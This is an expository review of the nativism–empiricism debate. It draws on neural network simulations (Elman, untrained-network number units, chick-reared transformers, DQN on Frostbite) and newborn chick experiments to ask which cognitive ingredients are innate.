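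According to Elman, a short memory filters the input. A network that can use only three or four words at a time learns only simple fragments of long sentences. From these it can learn to tell nouns from verbs and singular from plural, and which verbs take objects. These distinctions then limit the solutions it tries as its memory grows. A network that can use whole sentences from the start has many more ways to find a rule that works fairly well but is wrong.

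Elman also showed that starting small can harm learning. For example, a network might have to answer 1 when two inputs differ and 0 when they match. If it does not see the case where both inputs are 1 until late in training, it learns to answer 1 whenever either input is 1, and it usually cannot recover. So on his account, a restricted start helps only if the early examples point towards the right solution.

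### The failed replication

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, could not reproduce the benefit of staged input. They used a network of the same design and a very similar grammar, and in most versions they added semantic constraints. For instance, when "walk" took an object, the subject had to be human and the object had to be a dog. Across six versions of the language, they trained 20 networks on the full mixture of sentences from the start and 20 on increasingly complex sentences, then compared the best 16 of each.

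Starting with the full language gave better results overall, and starting small did not do better in any of the six versions. It did particular harm in the version without constraints of meaning, which was closest to Elman's. Rohde and Plaut found a benefit only when every sentence was complex and relative clauses gave no information about the nouns they described, conditions that natural languages do not meet.

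They argue that these networks start small by themselves, first learning relations between neighbouring words and then using them to find relations between words further apart. Simplified input is therefore unnecessary, and it can lead a network to learn patterns that it later has to unlearn.

Training settings might account for some of the conflict. Elman set the initial weights within 0.001 of zero, whereas Rohde and Plaut used values up to 1. When they adopted settings like his, error was about 20 times as high as with their own, even for networks that started with the full language. This suggests that his network failed at first because of poor settings. It does not explain why a gradual schedule made it succeed, since Rohde and Plaut still found that starting small worsened performance under the same settings. Elman also reported that he had repeated both his failure and his success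 with several architectures and settings.

The 1997 experiments did not directly test limited memory. Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, reported that neither simplified input nor limited memory was necessary, and that both increasingly hindered learning as the language grew more like English. They concluded that children may need neither special teaching nor special limits to learn the structure of a language. Marcus (1999), in a reply with the same title, questioned whether such networks could remove the need for learning devices specific to language.

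Later research supports a weaker version of Elman's idea. People sometimes benefit from an ordered start. *Under what conditions can recursion be learned?* (Poletiek, Conway and colleagues, 2018) reports this advantage in two experiments on learning artificial grammars. Ordering training data from simple to complex has had mostly disappointing results in language models. It was the most popular method in a 2023 contest to train models on no more than 100 million words, where 13 of the 31 teams tried it. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of these attempts brought no consistent improvement, although one did well.

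The idea that growing memory helps language learning has had a partial revival. In *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025) trained a small language model on five million words of speech to children. They simulated growing memory by penalising attention to distant words and relaxing the penalty during training. The model chose the grammatical sentence of a pair 62.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for a model with no memory limit and 56.8% for one with a fixed limit. But on subject-verb agreement, which was central to Elman's simulation, all the models stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing.

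*Beyond Static and Linear* (Bu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did not reproduce this gain with the same kind of penalty, though it used different training data. Its models did learn grammar better with another mechanism, which learns to discount earlier words according to what comes in between. With that mechanism, relaxing the limit worked better than gradually imposing it, as Elman would have expected. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the kind of memory limit, and nobody has shown that children have the helpful kind.

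Timing may matter more at the end of childhood. Some connectionists had suggested that languages become harder to learn with age because earlier learning becomes entrenched, without any innate change in the brain. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024), models exposed to a second language late showed no such effect under ordinary training. The effect appeared when the experimenters made the weights harder to change partway through training. This is evidence that learning alone need not produce a critical period, though earlier learning might become entrenched in a brain even if it does not in a large model.

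### What an untrained network can detect

Architecture can have effects before any learning takes place. *Visual Number Sense in Untrained Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2021) reported that a convolutional network contains units that respond most to a particular number of dots, even if it has never been trained. According to an earlier summary of the work, *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020), the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer of AlexNet, a network for recognising objects in photographs, which destroyed what it had learned. They then showed it between 1 and 30 dots, using three sets of images so that number would not always go with the same visual features.

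Kim and colleagues traced the effect to two simpler kinds of response, one that rises with the number of dots and one that falls. In an invented example, one unit's activity equals the number of dots up to 8 and then stays at 8. A second unit's activity is 8 for up to 8 dots, then drops by one for each further dot. If a third unit adds the two, its activity is 12 when there are 4 dots, 16 when there are 8, and 12 when there are 12, so it looks like a detector for "eight". A network with many random connections will contain some such combinations by chance.

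The same research group reported a similar result for faces. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, 100 random networks had an average of 250 units each in the last convolutional layer that responded more to faces than to other images. That is only 0.58% of the layer's 43,264 units, but it is well above the 43 or so expected by chance at a significance threshold of 0.001. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* extends the result to other kinds of object, from a set that included monitors, beds and chairs. People cannot have evolved a system specifically for seeing monitors, so a unit that prefers one category is weak evidence of a system designed for that category.

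*On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) had already questioned a 2019 report of number units in a network trained to recognise objects. That report was based on screening 37,632 units with only seven images for each combination of number and image type. With 20 images, the share of selective units fell to about 2%, and with enough images it fell to zero. The critics added that the same flawed analysis would find number units even in an untrained network. They regarded this result as absurd, but Kim and colleagues presented it as a discovery.

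The criticism is serious, but the units that disappear when more images are used may still respond to number. The analysis counts a unit as number-selective only if number affects its response and image type does not. Using more images makes a small effect of image type easier to detect, so the analysis can exclude a unit that also responds to number.

A better test is whether the whole layer carries usable information about number. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to read the activity of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and choose the picture with more dots. It was right 84.5% of the time with an untrained network and 85.4% with one trained to recognise objects. The untrained network therefore contained information about number, but it had no way to use it without the classifier, which had itself learned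 from examples.

The two networks differed when the task was to choose the picture with the higher proportion of white dots but that picture had fewer white dots. Young children find such conflicts hard and improve with age. The untrained network scored 49.9%, no better than guessing, and the trained one scored 60.6%. To find out why, Cho and colleagues measured how each layer's activity changed with number and with proportion. In all 12 designs they studied, training made the two patterns of change more distinct. The networks had not been trained on number, and training without labels, or even on structured artificial images, had a similar effect.

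A network's architecture thus seems to provide a crude sensitivity to number, which ordinary visual experience refines. *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* gives a similar account, in which number sense comes from a layered network and a rule for learning by observation. But neither account yet explains how the newborns in Izard's experiment matched the number of syllables they heard to the number of objects they saw, because these networks only process images.

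### Is the dispute about words?

A more radical response is to stop asking what is innate. *Short Arms and Talking Eggs* (Spencer, Blumberg and colleagues, 2009) argues that the debate between nativists and empiricists distracts researchers from how development works. Its developmental systems approach holds that each ability emerges through a cascade of interactions between genes, cells, bodies and surroundings, so it makes little sense to ask which part of the process is innate. Experience, on this view, includes much more than learning. For instance, a duckling's own calls inside the egg affect how it later responds to its mother's call.

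Elman and colleagues agree with much of this. They stress that one ability can have many causes, some of them long past, and that a small change in timing can have large effects. They also say that some researchers who share this outlook put less weight on representations than Elman and colleagues do.

The argument is sound as a warning about causes, but it does not make every version of the old question meaningless. Researchers can still ask which experiences an ability depends on, and whether it would develop without any experience of seeing objects. Spencer and colleagues need these answers too, because a cascade explains an ability only once researchers have identified its steps.

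Nativists can raise another objection. Suppose a child's architecture and growth schedule are so restrictive that every normal childhood ends with the belief that hidden objects persist. The belief was then settled before the child saw anything, so it seems arbitrary to call the constraints innate but not the knowledge. Elman and colleagues come close to describing this case when they accept that architecture and timing might "highly favor the emergence of specific knowledge". But they insist that the knowledge itself would not be innate, because it still needs suitable experience to develop. They also allow that it might be possible to reinterpret some nativist proposals, such as Alan Leslie's innate mechanisms for understanding objects and minds, in terms of architecture and timing.

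The dispute is therefore partly about the word "knowledge". Elman and colleagues reserve it for a finished pattern of connections, while a nativist may apply it to whatever makes that pattern inevitable. Elman and colleagues recognised that others might reject their definition and invited such critics to offer an equally explicit one.

Untrained networks make the choice of terms harder. Karmiloff-Smith and her co-authors had conceded that tools and knowledge would be difficult to separate in a network that reached the same result whatever input it received. A random network can have units that respond to number before it has received any input. It is not the cortical system they had asked Clark for, and its number units are far simpler than a belief about objects. But nobody wired those units individually, and the network did not learn them, so neither "innate representation" nor "learned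 representation" fits them well.

Other parts of the dispute are about facts. One is whether a constraint produces a belief only in normal surroundings or in any surroundings. These possibilities lead to different predictions. If hidden objects actually vanished, only a child whose wiring guaranteed the belief in persistence would keep expecting them to return. The two sides also disagree about whether the constraints are specific to one subject, as Gopnik thought the KE family's disorder was, or help with many. Spelke argues that a child must pick out objects before learning about them, which implies that some expectations, whatever they are called, are in place before the relevant experience.

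## What do newborn animals reveal about the starting state?

*When shapes are more than shapes* points out that experimenters cannot deprive human babies of early learning, so babies may never be suitable for studying inborn biases. Experimenters cannot, for example, keep a baby from seeing anything before a test or raise it in a world where hidden objects vanish. *Face processing in animal models*, a 2024 review, reports that newborns prefer faces within an hour of birth and may do so even before birth. But few abilities appear that early, and the four-month-olds in the rod experiment had already had months to learn.

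Newborn monkeys, rats and pigeons have a similar drawback. They need a caregiver, and *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* notes that experience with the caregiver could affect how their vision develops. Chicks can walk on their first day and can be raised alone, so an experimenter can control what a chick sees from its first visual experience.

### How to raise a chick on screens

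Justin Wood's group at Indiana University has automated this kind of controlled rearing. The eggs hatch in darkness, and experimenters wearing night-vision goggles carry each chick to its own chamber. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes white plastic chambers 66 cm long, 42 cm wide and 69 cm high. Monitors on two opposite walls show the only objects the chick sees. Cameras record the chick day and night, and software adds up the time it spends near each monitor.

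The method relies on filial imprinting, in which a young bird learns the features of a conspicuous object soon after hatching and then stays close to it. The object is normally its mother, but the bird can imprint on almost anything. McCabe (2026) reports in *Filial Imprinting* that chicks that spend 15 minutes with a rotating red box still prefer it to a blue cylinder two days later. Researchers measure the preference as the percentage of a chick's approach, or of its time near the two displays, that goes to the familiar one, so 50% means no preference. To test whether a chick recognises its object from a new angle, they show the object from that angle on one monitor and an unfamiliar object on the other.

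### A crude attraction and a learner

Before they imprint, chicks that have never seen a hen approach a stuffed jungle fowl, the chicken's presumed ancestor. According to *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, the arrangement of the eyes and mouth attracts them. The attraction is broad enough that they also approach a stuffed duck or polecat, even though polecats prey on birds. It does not appear in chicks that sit quietly in a dark incubator. Handling them and putting them in a running wheel brings it out, so it depends on some experience, but not on seeing a hen.

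Brain damage can disrupt imprinting without eliminating this attraction. When researchers destroyed a part of the forebrain that stores memories of the imprinted object, chicks lost their learned preferences for coloured boxes, but their preference for the jungle fowl only weakened.

In 1991 John Morton and Mark Johnson drew on the chick research to propose that babies come to recognise faces through two processes. Conspec draws a newborn's attention to anything laid out roughly like a face, and Conlern learns what particular faces look like. Similarly, a chick's attraction leads it towards animals, and imprinting teaches it which animal to follow. The attraction can be crude because the first animal a chick meets is usually its mother. The account combines a little built-in content with a learner that need not be specific to faces at the start. *Face perception and processing in early infancy*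 notes that some researchers explain even the newborn's preference by general properties of vision, without a face detector.

Giorgio Vallortigara's group has found a similar attraction to movement. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* (2005), Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato turned a film of a walking hen into 13 moving points of light. They tested 765 chicks that had hatched in darkness, with 95 or 100 in each comparison. Each chick spent six minutes in an 80 cm runway with a different animation at each end. The chicks preferred the walking hen to the same points turning as a rigid shape or moving at random. But they showed no preference between the hen and a walking cat, or between the hen and a scrambled version in which each point kept its own movement but started from a different place.

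The chicks seem to favour semi-rigid motion, in which some points keep a fixed distance from each other while others do not, as in the limbs of any vertebrate. This preference is innate content, but there is very little of it. It would help a chick find its mother, but it does not include knowledge of what a hen looks like or that animals have goals.

Later experiments found more unlearned preferences. Bliss, Vasas and colleagues (2023), in *A spontaneous gravity prior*, found that chicks hatched in the dark approach things that move upwards, which only living things do consistently. Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024), in *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, found that female chicks prefer two point-light hens facing each other to two facing away from each other, while males have no preference.

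At least one finding of this kind has not held up in Wood's chambers. In 2016 Vallortigara's group reported that chicks learn which shape tends to follow which in a sequence. After two hours with one sequence, the chicks spent only 37% of a six-minute test near it and the rest near a new one. Wood, Johnson and Wood (2019), in *Automated Study Challenges the Existence of a Foundational Statistical-Learning Ability*, exposed 12 chicks to a sequence for a week and then collected 5,600 minutes of test data from each. These chicks showed no preference between the familiar order and a new one, spending 49.4% of their time near the familiar order, but they spent 65.2% of their time near familiar shapes when the alternative was new shapes. Santolin, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical learning in domestic chicks is modulated by strain and sex*, then found the effect again in another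 strain.

The difference in exposure may explain the conflict. McCabe describes a preference for slight novelty that appears early in imprinting and later fades, so the two teams may have tested chicks at different stages. The evidence for a preference for biological motion comes from much larger groups of chicks, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

### A world where hidden objects teleport

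In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2024) tested whether chicks expect hidden objects to persist. Eight chicks spent their first four days with one object in an otherwise empty virtual room, so they never saw one thing hide another. Two virtual screens then rose from the floor. In the easier test, the object moved behind one of them. In the harder test, a screen slid in front of the object and then returned to its place with the object still behind it.

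The object stayed hidden for two minutes. In the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen in the easier test, and seven of the eight did so in the harder one. These results show that chicks can find a hidden object without having grown up among objects that hide each other. They are averages over more than 700 trials per chick, so they do not show what a chick did on its first trial.

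The second experiment used eight more chicks. Four grew up watching the object disappear behind one of two screens and reappear from behind the same one. The other four always saw it reappear from behind the opposite screen, as if it had teleported. Each chick saw thousands of these events, and the object's return was equally predictable for both groups. When the experimenters then left the object hidden, all eight chicks spent more time near the screen where it had disappeared, even though the second group had never seen it come back there.

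In the earlier odds example, a learner with a head start changed its mind after ten contrary observations. Thousands of observations should have overcome any ordinary head start if the chicks were learning from them. Their behaviour therefore seems to reflect an expectation that this kind of evidence cannot change, rather than a strong belief. Wood and colleagues suggest that waves of activity in the retina before hatching could train the brain to expect continuous motion, and that this expectation could then become fixed when a critical period ends.

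Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about neuroscience, offers another explanation in *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence*. His hunch is that a structure in the brainstem keeps an estimate of where something worth approaching is, and moves that estimate along with the object. Such a system would work well only in a world where objects persist, but it would not learn from experience. This explanation would fit Spelke's suspicion that core systems lie in deep brain structures.

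The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it records where a chick goes, not what it expects. A chick might learn that its object teleports and still be unable to stop itself from going to where the object vanished. The teleporting experiment also used only the easier kind of hiding and had four chicks in each group.

Experience can still affect this ability. Wood and colleagues report that chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place are worse at finding hidden ones. Chicks may therefore need to see objects move continuously in the open, even if they do not need to see anything go behind a screen.

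### Networks in the same chambers

In a 2013 study of object recognition, Wood raised 35 chicks, each with a single object that rotated back and forth through 60 degrees. In their second week, the chicks chose between an unfamiliar object and their own, which was shown from the familiar range of viewpoints or one of 11 new ranges. They recognised their object from all 12, even when its new image differed more from the familiar image than the unfamiliar object's image did. From this, Wood made the strong claim that powerful recognition machinery is "an inherent feature of the newborn brain".

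*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) tested whether a general learner could do the same. The researchers built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine and moved a simulated chick through it. The chick's camera recorded 80,000 small images for each of the four rearing conditions, and the researchers trained vision transformers on them. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate. It lacks a convolutional network's built-in assumptions about space.

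The training used no labels. If $z_t$ is the network's internal code for the image at time $t$, and $s$ measures how similar two codes are, the network adjusted its connections to reduce

$$L_t=-\log\frac{e^{s(z_t,z_{t+1})/\tau}+e^{s(z_t,z_{t+2})/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq t}e^{s(z_t,z_k)/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is a constant set to 0.5, and the sum covers the other images in the batch. The loss falls when the codes for three successive images, which span about 300 milliseconds, become more alike than the codes for images further apart in time. As an object turns, each view therefore gets a code close to the next view's code, and the views in between can link views that look quite different.

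The researchers then froze the network and trained a simple classifier to tell the two objects apart by their codes. They trained it on 11 ranges of viewpoint and tested it on the twelfth. The transformers did at least as well as the chicks. Their training was not unusually long, since 80,000 images at ten per second amount to a little over two hours of looking.

In the 2024 experiments, Pandey and colleagues measured how much of this success comes from a network's architecture. They compared convolutional networks before and after training, and some results were as follows, where guessing would score 50%:

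| Convolutional network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from successive images | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, learning from altered copies of each image | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, learning from altered copies of each image | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The deepest network could do much of the task before it had seen anything, while the shallowest had to learn nearly all of it. Both ended up with similar scores, so the final score is little guide to how much ability a network started with. The networks that learned from successive images also tended to do worse on the same viewpoints as the chicks. The researchers, who included Wood, withdrew his 2013 conclusion and now argue that a newborn brain starts with a general mechanism for learning from changes over time.

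### What a match can show

The match shows that the views available in the chamber are enough for a learner of this kind. This removes one argument for innate object knowledge, which is that a chick that has seen only one object has too little experience to learn from. It does not show that the chick learned in the same way, or that the chick started with no knowledge of objects. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how similar the underlying processes are.

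The chicks and networks also received different input. The simulated chick kept its gaze on the object while crossing the chamber, so the images sampled possible views and did not record what any real chick saw. The classifier learned from labelled examples of both objects, which no chick had. When the researchers replaced it with a test that needed no labels, the convolutional network and three of the four transformers still treated the familiar object as more familiar, but the largest transformer showed no reliable difference.

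*A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* put various learning algorithms into artificial chicks. Every real chick learned to recognise an object against new backgrounds, but none of the artificial ones did. When networks do match chicks at recognition, the match may therefore depend on the particular task, or on how researchers trained and tested the networks.

Like any learner, the transformers also had a bias, because their learning rule favours grouping things seen in quick succession. This bias is loosely related to Spelke's principle of continuity, but it concerns images and does not cover hidden objects. Chicks seem to depend on something similar, since they fail to develop normal object recognition if the object they see moves too fast or jerkily.

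The same rule can organise a network before it sees any objects. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained transformers on up to 160,000 frames of simulated retinal waves, with settings based on chicks. Early layers became sensitive to the angle of lines, and later layers began to group objects by shape rather than colour. Neither change occurred when the researchers scrambled the order of the frames.

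Genes help to build the retina that produces the waves and the brain that learns from them, so the researchers go too far when they conclude that genes need not have a central role in organising the visual system. The experiment does make part of Spelke's guess about activity before birth more plausible, but her guess was about solid bodies and collisions, and the researchers tested for lines and shapes.

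### From chicks to babies

The experiments on hidden objects are the core-knowledge theorists' best evidence. Chicks that had never seen an object go behind a screen still acted as though objects persist, and contrary experience did not change this. A learner that only adapted to its surroundings should have learned where the teleporting object would return. Researchers who favour mechanisms can reply that retinal waves and a critical period might produce the same rigidity, but they have not yet built a model in which this happens. They have the better case on object recognition, because a general learner succeeded at it with the experience a chick gets.

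Neither result necessarily applies to babies. Birds and mammals process what they see with similar circuits, but the circuits form clusters in birds and layers in the mammalian cortex. Chick research has led to a discovery about babies at least once, when it prompted the search for newborns' attraction to faces. But newborn babies cannot yet perceive a smoothly moving rod as complete behind a block, so the two species do not start with equally mature vision. A chick must also keep track of its mother within days of hatching, which a baby doesn't need to do because its parents keep track of it. Chicks may therefore have evolved to hatch with an ability that babies have months to learn.

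## What are the "core ingredients", and which of them are innate?

Lake and colleagues wrote their list of core ingredients as a guide to building machines and left open which ingredients are innate. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the final version of their paper in 2017, with 27 commentaries and a reply.

In "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People", Lake and his colleagues contrasted two ideas of learning. In pattern recognition, a learner finds features that go with a label or a reward. In model building, the learner works out what causes what, and can then use its model to explain an event, imagine a different outcome or plan an action. They thought the neural networks of the time mostly recognised patterns. They chose ingredients that might explain how people build models so quickly.

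| Group | Ingredient | What it does | Content or mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up software | Intuitive physics | Represents objects as solid things that persist and move on smooth paths | Content |
| Start-up software | Intuitive psychology | Represents agents as pursuing goals efficiently | Content |
| Rapid model building | Compositionality | Makes new concepts by combining familiar parts | Mechanism |
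| Rapid model building | Causality | Favours models that resemble the process behind the data | Mostly mechanism |
| Rapid model building | Learning-to-learn | Uses earlier tasks to learn new ones faster | Mechanism |
| Fast thinking | Approximate inference | Finds good answers without checking every possibility | Mechanism |
| Fast thinking | Planning combined with habit | Plans with a model when that is worth the effort and otherwise relies on stored values | Mechanism |

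Lake and colleagues did not divide their list into content and mechanism, and some items include both. Compositionality is a mechanism for combining parts, but the parts are content. Intuitive physics also includes both. Lake and colleagues favour the idea that people simulate a scene roughly as a video-game engine does, with approximate shapes, weights and forces. The assumption that blocks are solid is content, but the simulator that uses it is a mechanism, and it can answer many different questions, such as whether a tower would still fall if someone glued two of its blocks together. By contrast, a 2016 network called PhysNet needed at least 100,000 scenes to learn to answer one question, whether a stack of two to four blocks would fall.

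Lake and colleagues make a similar argument about intuitive psychology. Suppose that one character blocks another's way to a box. A learner could use a simple cue, such as "blocking is unfriendly", but it would need an exception for when the box holds something dangerous and only the blocker knows, and another for when the blocked character is a villain. A learner that assumes people choose efficient ways to reach their goals, given what they believe, can instead infer what each character wants and knows from how they move. Lake and colleagues also cite Hamlin's reports that infants tell helpers from hinderers, which the ManyBabies 4 replication later failed to confirm. The failed replication matters little to their argument, which requires only that people understand goals well before they start playing a video game.

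They value early ingredients, whether learned or innate, partly because the earlier an ingredient appears, the more likely later learning is to depend on it. Early appearance alone is weak evidence of that dependence, because some early abilities contribute little to later learning. A newborn's grasping reflex, for example, fades within months.

### Learning a letter from one example

"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" uses handwriting as one of its two test cases. Neural networks could already read handwritten digits about as well as people, with an error rate of 0.2%, but they trained on a standard set with 6,000 examples of each digit. After seeing one example of an unfamiliar letter, a person can recognise it in other people's handwriting, draw new versions of it, divide it into strokes, and invent other letters that might belong to the same alphabet.

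In 2015, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum published a program that could do much of this, using a method called Bayesian program learning. The program represents a letter as a short set of instructions for drawing it. The instructions take simple pen movements from a library, join them into strokes, and specify how the strokes connect. Given a new letter, the program searches for the instructions most likely to have produced it. It can then draw new examples by following those instructions with slight variations.

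The program therefore combines three of the ingredients: it builds letters from parts, represents the causal process that produces them, and learns from other alphabets which movements are common and how much a letter usually varies. After training on only five alphabets, about 150 characters in all, it matched people at recognising and drawing new characters from one example. Lake and colleagues report that neural networks did much worse at recognition after the same amount of training.

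But the researchers had supplied part of the structure that made the program work, and they acknowledged that people might learn that structure. The program's success is good evidence that it helps to think of letters as drawn strokes, but it is no evidence that anyone is born thinking of them that way.

### Five minutes of Frostbite

The other test case was Frostbite, an Atari game from 1983. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, and has to get inside before time runs out while avoiding birds, bears and the water. In 2015 the AI company DeepMind reported that its deep Q-network, or DQN, reached human level or better on 29 of 49 Atari games, but not on Frostbite. DQN played each game for 924 hours, while the professional player it was compared with played for about two.

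Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the paper, tried the game themselves after watching two minutes of expert play. *Avoiding frostbite* (Tessler, Goodman and Frank, 2017) then reported a small experiment with 20 people recruited online. Everyone played for five minutes, but half of them first read a description of how the game works. Those who read it averaged 2,440 points, and the others averaged 1,333. The professional had averaged 4,335.

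| Player | Time spent playing | Score as a share of the professional's |
|---|---|---|
| Original DQN | 924 hours | Under 10% |
| Improved DQN | 5 hours | Under 2% |
| Improved DQN | 100 hours | 8% |
| Improved DQN | 200 hours | 44% |
| Improved DQN | Full training | 172% |
| Recruits without a description | 5 minutes | 31% |
| Recruits with a description | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Ullman | 15 minutes | 180% |
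| Tenenbaum | Up to 20 minutes | 155% |

Ullman's and Tenenbaum's scores each come from a single game, and both had a stake in doing well. The recruits had no such stake, yet they got further in five minutes of play than the improved network did in 100 hours. By 2017 networks could beat the professional at Frostbite, so the remaining difference between people and networks was how fast they learned.

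One reviewer of the paper objected that the comparison was unfair because adults come to Frostbite with years of experience of objects, goals and other games, whereas DQN started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said this was their point, because people never start from scratch. But that prior experience also means the game cannot separate what people are born with from what they learned before playing it. To separate the two, an experimenter would need players whose history is fully known, like the chicks in Wood's chambers.

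People can also change goals easily. If someone asked a good player to get the lowest possible score, or to touch each ice floe exactly once, the player could probably adapt at once, while DQN would need retraining. This is because DQN learns only Q(s, a), the total future reward it expects after taking action a in situation s. A player who has a model of the game can calculate that value:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

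Here $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to situation $s'$, $R(s')$ is the reward for reaching it, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. A new goal changes $R$ but not $P$, so a player who knows $P$ can work out the new values without more practice. DQN cannot, because its stored values combine the old goal with the workings of the game.

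Planning in this way is slow. Lake and colleagues think people therefore combine it with stored values, so that a plan becomes a habit with practice. Some of that practice can be imagined using the model, perhaps during dreams or quiet rest. Lake and colleagues suggest a similar shortcut for perception, in which a network learns to guess the answer that slower reasoning would reach.

### How a general learner can acquire a specific expectation

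Learning-to-learn makes it harder to say what is innate, because it can turn a general ability into a specific expectation. Suppose a learner draws black and white marbles from bags and considers two hypotheses: every bag holds marbles of only one colour, or every bag holds an even mix of the two. The learner draws four marbles from each of three bags, putting each marble back before drawing the next. Two of the bags give only black marbles, and the other gives only white.

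If every bag holds one colour, four draws from a bag always match. If every bag is an even mix, the first marble can be either colour and each of the next three has a 1 in 2 chance of matching it, so all four match with a probability of 1/8. For three bags, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{1\times1\times1}{\frac18\times\frac18\times\frac18}=512$$

A learner who began with even odds now favours the one-colour hypothesis by 512 to 1. The probability that the next two marbles from a new bag will match is

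$$\frac{512}{513}\times1+\frac{1}{513}\times\frac12\approx0.999$$

After seeing a single marble from a new bag, the learner can now predict the colour of the next one almost with certainty. Before it had seen any marbles, the probability of a match was 0.75. The learner started out able to consider both hypotheses, with no preference between them, but an observer who arrived at this point might easily conclude that it was born believing that bags hold one colour. Psychologists call a general belief of this kind, which guides learning about particular cases, an overhypothesis.

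Sampling many bags also helps. Suppose the learner also considers the hypothesis that bags differ, with each equally likely to hold one colour or an even mix. Under this hypothesis, four draws from a bag match with probability 9/16. Four matching marbles from each of three bags therefore favour "every bag holds one colour" over this alternative by about 5.6 to 1. Twelve matching marbles from a single bag would favour it by only 2 to 1, because one bag is poor evidence about the others.

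Overhypotheses help people learn about causes. Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2010) point out that people without strong background knowledge often learn little from correlations, even when they have plenty of data. But someone with the right background knowledge might conclude that a new fruit causes indigestion just from seeing that it has crescent-shaped segments.

### Minimal nativism

*Learning a Theory of Causality* (Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum, 2010) applied this reasoning to something much more abstract, the general idea of a cause. Many psychologists had assumed this idea is innate, partly because nobody had shown how a child could learn it.

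The idea centers on interventions, which are actions that come from outside the system they affect. If a child presses a switch on a whim, nothing in the lamp made her do it, so if the lamp lights up, the press probably caused the light. Goodman and colleagues expressed this as two laws: an intervention does not depend on anything else in the system, and it directly affects at most one thing.

They then simulated an ideal learner that compared 691 theories. Each theory combined up to five laws from a list of eleven, which included the two correct laws and some useless ones, such as a law that nothing causes anything. The learner observed 50 separate systems, each with four variables, and had to infer both the general theory and the causal links within each system. It judged a theory T from the data D as follows:

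$$P(T\mid D)\propto P(T)\prod_{s}\sum_{M}P(D_s\mid M)\,P(M\mid T)$$

Here $D_s$ is the data from system s, and M is one possible set of causal links in that system. In the marble example, T would be a hypothesis about all bags, s a particular bag, and M one possibility for what that bag contains. The formula multiplies together the evidence from every system, so the learner can become confident about T while still unsure about each M.

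In most runs, the learner found the correct theory with fewer than 30 observations of each system, often before it had worked out the systems themselves. With about 60, it identified causal links as well as a learner that started with the correct theory. Goodman and colleagues call this early learning of general principles the "blessing of abstraction". Variety helped, as it did with the marbles. Learning was very slow when they took the same total number of observations from only five systems.

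The learner also needed a clue about which events were interventions, and it learned extremely slowly without one. But a feature that marked only half of the interventions worked nearly as well as one that marked them all, and so did two features that each marked a quarter. An infant might get such clues from the feeling of acting deliberately, or from an early tendency to notice agents.

Goodman and colleagues therefore propose a "minimal nativism", in which infants start with powerful general abilities to represent and test theories, along with a few weak, specialised detectors that make useful events stand out. The chicks' attraction to anything that moves like an animal would be a good example of one.

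The simulation shows only that such learning is possible in principle. The learner checked every theory on its list, which no child could do, and the list contained the correct theory because the researchers had included the laws that make it up. Goodman and colleagues accept that a language rich enough to express the right theory is itself a significant innate structure. Evidence from children fits their proposal fairly well. Some parts of the adult understanding of causes seem to be missing at 18 months and even at 24, which would be surprising if all of that understanding were innate.

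Minimal nativism has more trouble explaining why Wood's chicks did not adapt to a world where objects teleport. A learner that had seen only mixed bags would come to expect mixed bags, so chicks that learned the same way should have come to expect objects to teleport.

The case for innateness thus differs from one ingredient to another. Some form of learning-to-learn must be innate, because a learner cannot learn all of its ability to learn. The simulated learner also needed compositionality from the start, since it built its theories by combining laws, but it could learn the general idea of a cause. Of the two kinds of start-up software, intuitive physics has the stronger evidence of innateness, mainly from the studies of chicks.

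### Learn the ingredients or build them in?

Many commentators on the 2017 paper accepted the ingredients but disagreed about how a machine should get them. Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues, in *Building on prior knowledge without building it in*, argued that the machine should learn them. They complained that the modellers had picked the handwriting program's starting knowledge to suit the task. They added that evolution could not have supplied that knowledge, because writing is a recent invention.

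Hansen and colleagues expected networks to acquire their own priors from many related tasks. Someone learning chess, for example, also learns to predict an opponent's moves and explain positions, and needs a way of representing the board that works for all of these tasks. A network can also learn how to learn. If it trains slowly on a long series of small problems, each with only one example to learn from, it can become quick at learning new problems of the same kind. Hansen and colleagues conceded that this training only roughly resembled what people experience.

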